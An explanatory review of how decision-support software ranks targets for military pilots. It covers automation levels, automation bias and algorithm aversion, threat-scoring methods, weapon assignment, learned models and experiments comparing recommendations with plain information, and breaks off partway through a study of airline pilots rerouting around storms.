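# Automated ranking of targets for pilots: the risks of priority suggestions and the case for human choice

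## What a priority suggestion is and where a pilot meets one

Some military aircraft carry software that ranks the objects their sensors have found. A priority suggestion is the software's advice that the crew should deal with one target before the others. This type of software is a decision-support system, which means that it informs or advises a person who formally makes the decision. The pilot may follow the suggestion, pick a different target or leave all of them alone. Such software is appealing because sensors can return more contacts than one person can study in the time available. People disagree about how much pilots still use their own judgement once the display recommends a target, and about whether it would matter if they used little. Most of the experiments on that question used command staff, missile operators, cadets or students, so their results apply to pilots in the cockpit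 only by inference.

A fighter pilot has six contacts on the display. Two carry the symbol for friendly aircraft, and one is a radar on the ground. The other three are hostile aircraft at different distances, and a box with the figure 1 surrounds the second nearest. That aircraft may be faster than the nearest one, or it may have turned towards the pilot, but the box does not show the reason. The box is advice based on several earlier results, any of which may be wrong. On the screen, however, it looks like another fact about the aircraft, alongside measurements such as its height and speed.

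### From detection to firing

There are six steps between a sensor return and a weapon leaving the aircraft, and people who write about such systems often conflate them. First, a sensor detects an object. The second step is combat identification, which is deciding whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, often by working out what type of aircraft or radar it is. The third step, ranking, depends on threat evaluation, an estimate of how dangerous or urgent each detected object is. Software usually turns this estimate into a score for sorting. Fourth, someone chooses which target to deal with, if any. The fifth step, weapon assignment, matches available weapons to chosen targets, and the sixth is firing.

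A priority suggestion automates the ranking of targets. The pilot still formally makes the choice, but the suggestion exists to influence it.

Treating identification and ranking as separate steps makes it easier to see where a mistake comes from. If the software identifies a friendly aircraft as hostile, even a faultless ranking method can put it at the top of the list. The software can also identify every contact correctly and still rank them badly, because danger depends partly on the pilot's plans, such as whether the pilot means to fly past a ground radar. Ranking contacts by danger may also produce a different order from ranking them by opportunity, since the aircraft that most threatens the pilot may be one that no weapon on board can reach.

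### Levels and stages of automation

The usual scale for how much of a task a computer takes over comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scale's best-known wording is in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Its ten levels of automation are paraphrased below.

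| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
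| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the human |

In deciding which contact to deal with first, the software does more at each level. At level 2 the display shows all six contacts and the pilot sorts them. At level 3 the software removes the two friendly aircraft and anything the missiles on board cannot hit, in this case the ground radar, which leaves three contacts in no particular order. At level 4 it puts the box with the figure 1 around one aircraft. At level 5 the pilot presses a button to accept the boxed aircraft, and the software then points the radar at it and readies a missile. At level 6, to take an example from defence, a sensor detects an incoming missile and the software will release decoy flares in two seconds unless the pilot cancels. Those two seconds are the veto window, the time a person has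 to stop an action before the system carries it out.

The level 3 display in this example is a filtered list, which shows the options that pass fixed tests without ranking them. It belongs at level 3 because the software has only narrowed the field, here to three aircraft that all passed the same tests. A filter can still do harm if a badly chosen test removes a contact the pilot needed to see, but it leaves the comparison among the remaining aircraft entirely to the pilot.

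A ranked list, which shows the options as the system ranks them, best first, is harder to place because two versions of the scale describe level 3 differently. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) restates the scale in nine levels for air traffic controllers and pilots. At level 3 the computer "prioritizes alternative ways to do the task", and at level 4 it "recommends one way to do the task". By that wording, a ranked list alone is level 3. In the 2000 version, level 3 covers narrowing the options but doesn't mention ordering them, so the same list goes slightly beyond it.

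The disagreement disappears once a designer marks one entry as the favourite. Removing every entry below it would not change the advice about what to do first, so the list works as level 4 however many alternatives the screen shows. Experiments, such as those that gave ranked lists to missile operators, can test whether people also treat the top line of an unmarked list as a recommendation.

A single number can mislead, though, because an aircraft may automate some parts of the work more than others. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. The ten levels mainly describe the last two. Detecting a target belongs to the first stage, identifying it to the second, choosing a target and assigning a weapon to the third, and firing to the fourth.

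Ranking targets falls between analysis and decision. An estimate that one aircraft is more dangerous than another is analysis, but "deal with this one first" is a decision, or a proposed one. The two can look identical on a display. A designer may regard the number beside each contact as information while the pilot reads it as an instruction, and neither would be misreading the display.

The scale describes what designers have built, but it may not predict how operators will use those designs. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe how people behave in complex systems, and that the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information. So we cannot tell from a level 4 label how often pilots will follow a system's suggestions.

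### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Sheridan wrote of users who do not quite trust automation and yet sometimes "expect it to know more than it really knows". The same person can have both of these separate faults.

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, or in place of one's own checks. It can lead to an error of commission, which is acting on wrong advice, as when the box surrounds a harmless aircraft and the pilot turns to attack it. It can also lead to an error of omission, which is missing something because the system did not point it out. One bad ranking can cause both errors at once if the pilot pursues the harmless aircraft while a dangerous one that the software ranked fifth approaches unnoticed.

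Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects correct automated advice. For example, a pilot distrusts the box around the suggested target and picks the nearest aircraft instead, and the boxed aircraft fires first.

Counting mistakes is not enough to diagnose either fault. Suppose a system has a reliability of 95 per cent, meaning that its advice is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a pilot working alone would pick the right target in 80. A pilot who always follows the system will make five errors of commission in 100 cases, compared with 20 mistakes when working alone. If the pilot had neither the time nor the information to catch the five, it is hard to call this bias. It becomes bias if the display held clear evidence against the advice and the pilot had time to look at it but did not. These figures are invented, but a real assessment also needs to compare people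 who have the advice with people who don't, on the same cases.

### Conditions in a fighter cockpit

How much checking a pilot can do depends on the cockpit. *Situational Adapting System supporting Team Situation Awareness* (Helldin, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with two serving Swedish pilots of the JAS 39 Gripen fighter, who had between 650 and 1,500 flight hours. The researchers, from the University of Skövde and the Gripen's maker, Saab, spent about an hour with each pilot. One interview covered teamwork and the other covered threats, so the remarks on threats may come largely from one man. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had set out to identify the cues fighter pilots use to judge a threat.

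Time was the first difficulty. After detecting a potential threat, a pilot may have a couple of minutes or only a few seconds before an enemy can shoot. Some threats require only a slight change of course or height, while others require as many as five to ten actions, or giving up the mission.

The information is also uncertain. Sensors give false readings, and the pilots wanted a mark of quality on the information that team members send each other over the data link between aircraft. The reliability of the information is one factor in judging a threat, along with the threat's type, its position and how long the aircraft has been exposed to it.

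A pilot's workload also includes keeping the aircraft safe, surviving and carrying out the mission, and these aims can conflict. Pilots have to remember a lot as well. They may have stopped thinking about a missile that an enemy launched 60 seconds ago while it is still on its way. Under stress, the pilots said, they lose track of the situation and stop following their team's fight. They asked for less on their screens, but it is hard to know what to remove. In a survey that Endsley published in 1993, air-to-air fighter pilots rated most items of information "important" or "very important".

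Helldin and colleagues thought that pilots might benefit from a system that evaluates and prioritises threats, but the pilots were doubtful. They argued that an aircraft has no data on where its pilot intends to fly, so its software cannot work out whether a given threat blocks the way. A pilot also often has several reasons for a manoeuvre, and the system has no access to them. The researchers accepted this and leaned towards a display that offers several defensive actions and shows how each would affect survival.

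Two pilots are a very small sample, and they were judging an idea rather than a machine they had flown. But their objection does not depend on how many pilots share it. Their point is that a ranking must account for the pilot's intention, which sensors do not supply. Software could infer some of that intention from the planned route, but not a change of plan that exists only in the pilot's head.

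### Aircraft systems, past and present

Researchers have been developing systems of this general type for fighter pilots for decades. The American Pilot's Associate and the French Copilote Electronique both aimed to support a single pilot. According to Helldin and colleagues, part of the work concerned which information to present and how to keep workload reasonable. Around 2000, the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory went further with a countermeasure manager, part of a project called POWER. This software started electronic jamming by itself and released chaff and flares, which decoy radar and heat-seeking missiles, but it only proposed manoeuvres. The same system was therefore at level 7 or higher for countermeasures and at level 4 for flying.

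Operational pilots tried a prototype in a simulator, on low-altitude attack missions. An observer rated their situational awareness higher with the system, and the pilots had a better opinion of it after the trial than before. This is some evidence against taking the Gripen pilots' doubts as final, but it is weaker than it sounds because the awareness rating does not show whether the pilots would have noticed a wrong proposal.

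The clearest example of a system in service that ranks targets is Longbow, the radar in the dome above the rotor of the American Apache helicopter. According to Lockheed Martin's *Unmatched Force-Multiplier*, it dates back to the US Army's search in the 1980s for a way to destroy heavily armoured ground targets, and the current AH-64E model still carries it. A brochure from Northrop Grumman, which builds the radar in a joint venture with Lockheed Martin, lists its functions in almost the order given above: it "searches, detects, locates, classifies, and prioritizes". Northrop Grumman's *AN/APG-78 Longbow Fire Control Radar* says that the radar classifies up to 256 moving and stationary targets at once, and that the system "then prioritizes the top 16" for the crew to evaluate and, if they wish, attack.

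Cutting 256 targets to 16 is level 3 automation. Ranking the 16 goes further, and reaches level 4 if the display marks one as the next to attack. As many as 240 classified targets fall outside the group that the crew is to look at first, and errors of omission could arise among them. The radar can also pass a target's location to the helicopter's separate sighting system for what Northrop Grumman calls "positive target identification". A target can therefore reach the top of the list before the crew has confirmed what it is, so the six steps need not come in a fixed order.

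The maker gives no rule for the ordering and no figures for how often it is right. Crews' experience with Longbow would apply only partly to a pilot alone in a fighter, because an Apache has a crew of two and mainly attacks targets on the ground.

### The F-35 test of 2026

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced on 23 February that it had flown an artificial-intelligence model on the F-35 fighter, in a demonstration called Project Overwatch at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The model ran within the aircraft's information fusion system, which combines data from its sensors. According to the company, the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters", and it put an independent combat identification on the pilot's display. Emitters are usually sources of radio-frequency signals, such as radars and communications systems (Breaking Defense, *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to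 quickly ID unknown contacts*, 2026). An F-35 is meant to fight at distances where the pilot cannot see the enemy, so the pilot relies on software to turn complex sensor readings into icons.

The model automated identification. The company's announcement contains nothing about ordering contacts, recommending a target or assigning a weapon. On the four-stage model this is analysis, one stage before a decision. The Jerusalem Post nevertheless described the result as helping pilots prioritise. The confusion is understandable, because a pilot will probably give an unknown contact higher priority once it is identified as a hostile radar, and a ranking program would presumably do the same. But if the identification is wrong, the pilot will carry a false belief about what is out there into every later step, with or without a ranked list.

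After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight. Breaking Defense reports that the US Air Force's existing process, which sends signals to analysts in Florida and returns updated data files, takes hours for a growing number of systems and can take months for older aircraft. Fast retraining also gives people less time to notice that the tool has mislabeled an emitter.

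Lockheed Martin claims that the tool improves situational awareness and speeds up decisions, but it publishes no error rate and no comparison with the identification software already on the aircraft. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) relays a 2025 warning that developers lack good training data because countries hide what their aircraft can do. Lockheed Martin paid for the work itself, without a specific Air Force contract. The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) found it unclear whether the tool is part of the F-35's current upgrades, and Lockheed Martin commits only to using the results for "future development and potential integration pathways".

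## How a system scores and orders targets

Makers of military software seldom publish how it ranks targets. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, reviewed work on ground-based air defence and noted that developers usually keep the workings of such systems secret, so each new team has to reinvent some of them. Academic researchers do publish their methods, mostly for land-based missile batteries and warships. A fighter's software may use different formulas, but it starts from similar measurements and also has to rank targets, so a pilot is likely to meet the same difficulties.

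In the systems that Roux and van Vuuren describe, the ranking program receives aircraft that another system has already classed as hostile or unknown, and it may treat all of them as threats. An unidentified airliner can therefore enter the list. The program also ranks one contact first even when every score is low.

### Inputs and simple rules

Sensors measure an aircraft's position, altitude, speed and course. The software uses these to calculate other quantities, such as the aircraft's distance from whatever needs protection and its time to arrival there. For a pilot, what needs protection is often their own aircraft.

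Roux and van Vuuren sorted the evidence into capability, the power to do damage, and intent, the will to do it. They considered capability fairly straightforward to assess from factors such as an aircraft's weapons and proximity. They called judgements about intent "very subjective", because software can only infer it from outward signs such as heading, altitude or a fire-control radar that has started transmitting.

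A year later, the same two researchers proposed running three kinds of model side by side (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008, *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*). The simplest kind only raises a flag, for example when an aircraft enters prohibited airspace or its speed departs sharply from its own average. These flags do not rank aircraft, because all flagged aircraft count the same.

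The second kind gives each aircraft a value between 0 and 1. Perhaps the most common rule uses time to arrival (distance divided by speed) and gives shorter times a higher value. Another rule compares the aircraft's course with the direction of the thing it might attack. An aircraft scores 1 if it is flying straight at that thing and 0 if it is flying past at a right angle or away.

Both rules measure geometry, whatever the designer calls the result. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) gives a higher "intent" value to a target that is heading for a defended site and will reach it sooner. An airliner descending towards a runway next to the site would also receive a higher value.

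### Weighted sums

Most designers want to use several measurements at once. The usual way is a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Each s is one measurement converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight showing how much that measurement matters.

Çöçelli and Arkın, two engineers from the Turkish company Aselsan, built such a weighted sum for small warships that lack the equipment to identify what they detect (*A Category Based Threat Evaluation Model Using Platform Kinematics Data*, 2017). They scored aircraft on time before a hit, speed, manoeuvring, heading and distance, in that order of importance. They based the weights on earlier studies and adjusted them after watching trial runs.

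In one simulation, an object followed the same kind of route twice, once as a ship and once as an aircraft. When it slowed down, the ship's score rose and the aircraft's fell. The designers had treated slowing down as suspicious in a ship, but in an aircraft they counted only speed as a sign of danger. Both decisions may be sensible, but an operator who saw only the scores would not know about them.

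The sum also counts some evidence twice, because time before a hit depends on distance and speed, which have their own entries. Çöçelli and Arkın noticed the overlap with speed in the part of their program that separates likely threats from other contacts. They left time out there but kept it in the ranking. Their tests used invented scenarios, so the results show that the scores moved as the designers expected, not that the ranking was right.

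Researchers still publish methods that rely on weights set by experts. *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) applies a technique in which experts compare factors two at a time, and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights. The weights are based on the experts' opinions, but the technique makes those opinions explicit and lets a reader check whether they are consistent.

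When there are several assets to protect, the system also needs a weight for each one. Roux and van Vuuren multiply an aircraft's threat to each asset by that asset's priority and add the results. Suppose a fighter is escorting a transport aircraft. One hostile aircraft has a threat score of 0.9 against the fighter and 0.3 against the transport, and another has scores of 0.1 and 0.6. If the transport has a priority of 0.8 and the fighter 0.2, the totals are 0.42 and 0.50, so the second aircraft ranks higher. With the same threat scores but priorities of 0.5 each, the totals are 0.60 and 0.35, and the first ranks higher.

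Experienced people do not seem to judge threats by simple addition. Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarised studies of US Navy air-defence staff, who had an average of three and a half years at sea in such roles. The six cues that mattered most to them were:

- where the aircraft came from
- its reply to an electronic friend-or-foe challenge
- intelligence reports
- its altitude
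- how near it was to a civil air lane
- its radar signals

Neither distance nor speed was among the six. The staff first assumed a type of aircraft, such as an airliner, and then adjusted their rating according to how well the data fitted. Looking at more cues did not lead to higher ratings, as it would have if they had simply added up evidence.

The researchers wrote a rule-based algorithm that imitates this process. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced staff, where 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together perfectly, and it stayed within the range of the experts' own disagreements. But this comparison measures only agreement with experts, who can share a mistake. Developers also have a commercial reason to aim for agreement. Roux and van Vuuren wrote that a system must confirm what operators already think if anyone is to buy it.

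### Probabilistic models

A weighted score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of anything. Probabilistic models are meant to produce numbers that do have such a meaning. The third and most elaborate model in Roux and van Vuuren's design estimates the chance that an aircraft will destroy a particular asset within a given time. In outline it multiplies three probabilities:

P(destroyed) = P(attack) × P(hit, if it attacks) × P(destroyed, if hit)

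If these were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the result would be 0.15. The full model repeats the calculation for each combination of aircraft, weapon and method of attack that the enemy might use, and accounts for how likely each one is.

One advantage is that designers cannot carelessly add metres to degrees, a type of mistake Roux and van Vuuren considered common in military work. But the model needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and habits, which is hard to get. The researchers suggested starting with expert opinion and intelligence reports, so the model still depends on subjective judgement, now expressed as a probability instead of a weight. They also thought operators should be able to switch the model off when the data are poor.

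Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, used a network of linked probabilities, in which evidence about one thing, such as the type of aircraft, changes the estimate of another, such as the threat it poses. They wanted to handle imperfect observations. That would be useful in a cockpit, where the data may be uncertain and incomplete (Helldin and Falkman, 2011, *Human-centred threat evaluation in future fighter aircraft*). But the software still has to reduce each estimate to a single number to sort the contacts.

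### One example with three contacts

In this invented example, three contacts are flying straight towards a pilot at constant speed, and identification software has estimated the probability that each is hostile.

| Contact | Distance | Closing speed | Time to arrival | Probability hostile | Probability ÷ time (per 1,000 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 km | 100 m/s | 200 s | 0.95 | 4.75 |
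| B | 40 km | 400 m/s | 100 s | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| C | 30 km | 280 m/s | 107 s | 0.50 | 4.67 |

Ranking the targets by distance gives the order A, C, B, while ranking them by time to arrival reverses it to B, C, A, even though both rankings use the same accurate measurements. Ranking by time may be closer to how pilots judge danger. In *Threat perception while viewing single intruder conflicts on a cockpit display*, pilots looked at photographs of a traffic display showing one other aircraft, and the time left until the closest approach had the most influence on how threatening they found that aircraft. However, the danger in that study was a collision, and pilots may judge an attack differently.

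Ranking by time puts B first even though B is probably not hostile. Dividing the probability by the time corrects for this and gives A, C, B, with A first because it is almost certainly hostile. Ranking by distance gives the same order for a different reason, so the pilot could not tell from the list which formula the software had used.

A weighted sum can rank any of the three first, depending on the weights. Suppose the nearness score is 1 − distance/(50 km) and the urgency score is 1 − time/(250 s). With equal weights, C scores 0.49 and the other two score 0.40, so C ranks first although it is neither the nearest nor the first to arrive. A ranks first if nearness has more than about 65 per cent of the weight, and B ranks first if nearness has less than 12.5 per cent.

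Merging finished lists does not remove the problem. Roux and van Vuuren suggest several ways to combine the lists that different models produce, including a weighted average. But if the software averages each contact's positions in the distance and time lists, A, B and C all get 2, and it must use some other rule to break the tie.

Now suppose B's measured speed could be wrong by up to 10 per cent in either direction. Its true speed is then between 360 and 440 m/s, and it will arrive in 91 to 111 seconds. C's 107 seconds fall within that range, so either could arrive first. If every speed in the range is equally likely and C's time is exact, B has about five chances in six of arriving before C. The list shows B above C whichever arrives first. As new measurements come in, the two could keep swapping places on the list even though neither changes speed or course.

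Software can calculate this uncertainty. *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023) explains that when a threat value depends only on an object's movement, the spread of possible values can be derived mathematically from the spread of the measurements. An ordinary ranked list leaves out this spread.

The ranking by probability and time is even more sensitive to small changes. A's score is less than 2 per cent higher than C's. If the identification software had put A's probability of being hostile at 0.93 instead of 0.95, C would rank first. Probably no identification method could justify so fine a distinction.

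### What the order leaves out

A pilot who sees "B, C, A" doesn't see the weights behind the order or the gaps between the contacts. In the list by time, C is 7 seconds behind B and A is 93 seconds behind C, yet each is one place below the last. The air-defence officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted distrusted numerical threat ratings because they felt that numbers made a subjective judgement look precise. They preferred "high", "medium" and "low". A ranked list leaves out the numbers but is in one way more precise than those words, because it puts two contacts in order even when both deserve the same word.

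Better measurement and more careful display would help with all of this, but not with considerations that were never among the inputs. A sensor can detect that A is flying towards the pilot, but A's crew may be lost, defecting or under orders not to fire. There may be a town beneath A, or a civil aircraft behind it. The pilot may have heard on the radio a minute ago that the mission has changed. The Gripen pilots interviewed in 2010 raised the same objection about their own plans, to which the aircraft's software had no access. A consideration missing from the inputs leaves a contact's score unchanged and adds no warning to it.

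Good sensors can determine which aircraft is nearest, but which one the pilot should attack also depends on what the pilot is trying to achieve, what the orders and the law allow, and who else might be hurt. More accurate distances do not supply that information. A designer can turn the choice into arithmetic only by deciding which factors count, and how much, before anyone knows the circumstances of the flight. A ranked list also leaves out the option of attacking none of the aircraft, which may be the right choice.

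### Ranking targets and assigning weapons

Even a perfect ranking by threat would not show which weapon to use on which target. Weapon assignment compares pairings of a weapon with a target and looks for the best set.

Roux and van Vuuren describe two ways for a program to assign weapons to targets. It can go down the ranked list and give each target the best weapon still available, or it can consider all the targets and weapons together. The difference shows in an example with two targets and two missiles, again with invented figures. The long-range missile has a 0.9 chance of hitting the first target and a 0.85 chance of hitting the second. The short-range missile has chances of 0.8 and 0.2. A program that works down the list uses the long-range missile on the first target and the short-range one on the second, which gives 1.1 expected hits. Swapping the missiles gives 1.65.

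The better plan gives the top target the worse missile, so a pilot who had seen only the ranking might think it was a mistake. Such a plan also becomes harder to find as the number of weapons and targets grows. Ten weapons and ten targets allow ten billion allocations if every weapon must go to some target. Mathematicians have shown that the general problem belongs to a class with no known fast method that always finds the best answer.

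Weapon assignment is still the better documented of the two problems. Roux and van Vuuren note that researchers have worked on solutions to it for years, whereas they call threat evaluation poorly defined because an operator's thinking is hard to reproduce in real time. But a program can look for the best assignment only after someone has decided what counts as best. Lötter and van Vuuren (2016), in *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence*, pursue three objectives at once, and when these conflict, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. A threat score is often one of the inputs, so an error in the ranking can carry over into an otherwise sound assignment.

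### What learned models change

Machine learning can set the weights so that people don't have to set them by hand. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits a set of examples or earns a high reward. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment*, regard setting the priorities of different attributes as the core difficulty. They train a neural network to do it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Unlike a simple list by distance, the network also takes the player's own situation into account.

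The scenarios come from games, where the rules define winning. Designers of a system for real pilots would have to write the reward. If the reward counted only aircraft shot down and aircraft lost, training would not teach the network to rank a target lower because people live beneath it.

When a system learns from examples, it matters who labelled them. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, a 2026 paper, reports that its model predicted intent with 93 per cent accuracy on test data. But the researchers had used their own rules to label each stretch of flight as "attacking" or "non-attacking", so the figure measures how often the model agreed with those rules. Nobody checked its answers against what any pilot had meant to do.

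In *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, Taşdemir and Atan (2026) collected 223 target cases from 56 earlier studies and described each case by 26 criteria, for a total of 5,798 values. The studies supplied only 1,552, so the researchers estimated the other 4,246, nearly three-quarters, from similar cases. For the criterion they call intent, they had values for 26 of the 223 cases.

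The network learned to reproduce a threat score that combined the scores in the earlier studies with a weighted sum of the criteria. Each criterion's weight is proportional to the number of studies that had used it. Distance, used in 49 studies, has a weight of 13.3 per cent, intent, used in 8, has 2.2 per cent, and time to arrival, used in 5, has 1.4 per cent. How often researchers use a criterion is a poor measure of danger, since they may use distance mainly because it is easy to measure. None of the 26 criteria counts civilians near the target.

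Another criterion raises a contact's score when little is known about it, so that operators do not overlook it. This precaution is defensible if pilots use the score only to decide where to look. It is much harder to defend if they treat it as advice on what to attack, because a civil aircraft with a broken transponder would move up the list.

Taşdemir and Atan report a correlation above 0.95 between the network's output and the scores it was trained to match. The fit is good, but people had created those scores using earlier methods. A neural network is also harder to inspect than a weighted sum, whose weights anyone can read once the maker discloses them.

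The researchers also asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target in the order they would engage them if all appeared at once. Their rankings differed widely. The model uses averages and medians of these rankings, so a pilot who received its advice would see a single order and no sign that the experts had disagreed.

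## Experiments that compare recommendations with plain information

To measure how a ranking of targets affects the decisions of the person who reads it, researchers give people the same problem with two different displays. One includes a recommendation, and the other shows only the information needed to work out the answer. The researchers also make some recommendations wrong on purpose, because people who check the advice can't be distinguished from people who follow it blindly when the advice is right.

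A full test measures how well people perform with correct advice, with incorrect advice and with no advice. Some of the best-known experiments lack the no-advice condition, and researchers cannot diagnose automation bias without it.

### Choosing a missile to redirect

The experiment closest to ranking targets involved ranking missiles. In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. The Navy expected that a single strike might involve up to 128 missiles. If a new target appeared after launch, such as a missile battery that had just switched on its radar, the controller would have to choose a missile to redirect and give up that missile's original target. Nobody had done this job before, so the designers had no experts to observe.

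In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain first mapped the decision with a decision ladder, a diagram developed by Rasmussen in 1976 that shows the steps in a decision and what the person knows after each one. They used it to see what a controller would no longer learn if software took over a step. Finding the missiles that have enough fuel and the right warhead is slow work that follows fixed rules, so the controller loses little by leaving it to software. Picking the best of those missiles is harder to hand over, because the formula may not take account of the fact that intelligence staff expect another target soon or that one missile's communications are failing. The Gripen pilots objected to threat rankings on similar grounds.

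The two researchers then tested a recommendation on paper with 64 undergraduates from an engineering class at the University of Virginia. Each student received a printed table with a row for every missile and a column for every target. One version was a filtered list. If a missile could reach the new target, its cell in that target's red column showed the time left to decide. Otherwise, the cell was empty. In the printed example, three of the four missiles could reach the new target.

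The other version added a circle beside each candidate, shaded from white for a poor fit to solid black for the best. A formula calculated the shading from the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could continue to loiter. The circles ranked the filtered list and changed nothing else in the table, so comparing the two versions is an unusually direct test of ranking.

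The students had an hour and a half of training, including six practice sessions. Six of the original 70 dropped out after scoring poorly in a quiz on reading the table. Each remaining student then did one trial with the circles and one without, in varying order, while classmates timed them with stopwatches. In the trial with circles, half the students also had intelligence that the formula ignored and that made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

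Students decided faster with the circles. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 such experiments, but the researchers published no times in seconds, so the practical gain is unknown. Accuracy did not clearly change overall (p = 0.222, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five), but it depended on the advice. Students with a correct recommendation generally chose the right missile, while those with an incorrect one gave more wrong answers (p = 0.024). Students with an incorrect recommendation also took no longer to answer, so there is no sign that the conflict between the circles and the intelligence made them stop and think.

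This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because students with the wrong recommendation also had the harder problem. They had to combine the table with a separate piece of intelligence, and some might have failed without any circles. The comparison lacks the accuracy of students who had the same intelligence and a plain table. The statistical test is also a poor fit, since it compares two answers from the same person, and the right and wrong recommendations seem to have gone to different students. Cummings and Guerlain wrote that their results did not establish cause and effect.

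They still left the ranking out of the next prototype, a working computer display. The software would find the candidate missiles automatically and show all of them, and the controller would choose without a recommendation. They described this as a cautious choice for a new weapon interface and planned to reconsider it after watching people use the display. That seems reasonable, because the gain in speed was unknown and an error could misdirect a missile. But the experiment did not test the filter, and if the software had wrongly left a missile out of the column, neither version of the table would have helped anyone notice.

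A later experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concerned the work of planners who match Tomahawk missiles to missions before launch. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed results from 16 participants, mostly MIT students, who could build the plan by hand or press a button for a complete one. The automatic plan always met the fixed requirements, such as the right warhead, but was usually not the best available, and the researchers told participants this in advance.

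In one of two five-minute scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions with 90 seconds left. The odds of using the automation were twice as high in that scenario, although with so few people the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.16 and 3.42. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the scenarios. Some participants refused to use the automation because they did not know the algorithm and thought they could do better. Others said afterwards that they should have used it once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

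The participant with the best score in the hurried scenario trusted the algorithm, asked it for a plan and then reassigned two missiles. One person's success proves little, but it is an example of using a recommendation as a draft. The algorithm also gave plans only on request, whereas a box around a target appears whether or not the pilot wants it.

### Four kinds of help in a targeting task

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied how much of the choice the software made, which the Tomahawk studies did not do. In a simulation of ground combat, their 18 participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it, so the task combined threat evaluation with weapon assignment.

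One kind of help, information automation, gave participants facts such as the distances between units and left the comparison to them. The other three kinds, all decision automation, proposed which friendly unit should engage which enemy. One gave a full list of possible pairings, another a short list, and the third a single pairing. The researchers tested the help at a higher and a lower level of reliability, and also measured performance without any help.

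Participants decided faster with correct automated help than with no help. At the higher level of overall reliability, wrong advice from all three kinds of decision automation reduced accuracy more than wrong output from information automation did. At the lower level, errors from both information and decision automation reduced accuracy.

In this experiment, a wrong recommendation did more harm than wrong information when the software was usually right, perhaps because people check reliable software less. Designers who make the software more reliable therefore have to weigh having fewer failures against the possibility that each one does more harm.

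The result fits the four-stage model that Parasuraman had helped to devise, which separates analysing information from selecting a decision. The three researchers advised that if designers cannot guarantee fully reliable decision automation, they should instead provide information or tools for inspecting the raw data. Eighteen people are too few to settle how performance losses vary across four kinds of help and two levels of reliability, and the small sample may partly explain why no clear gap appeared at the lower level.

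A display can also show a recommendation together with the information behind it. Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014), in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, studied the rapid reassignment of surveillance and reconnaissance assets. As the title indicates, imperfect recommendations did less harm when the display also showed their context. So the earlier result may partly be evidence against showing recommendations without context.

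### Routes around a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change the route of an aircraft in flight. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying and 1,800 in military aircraft. They worked at a desktop computer whose two screens showed a map, the weather, and the fuel and time each route would need.

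Ten pilots used each of three designs:

- With the first design, the pilot sketched a route on the map, and the computer worked out details such as fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
- With the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- With the third, the computer also proposed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem, on the assumption that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no rain.

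The third design comes closest to a priority suggestion, because the computer proposed a route before the pilot had begun to think about the problem. The instructions told pilots that they were free to keep the original route, take the computer's route or develop another.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases, which the researchers did not design to put the computer at a disadvantage. The first three had so many possible routes that the researchers expected pilots who could only sketch to have trouble finding an efficient one. In the second, they thought those pilots might overlook a headwind and choose the slower route.

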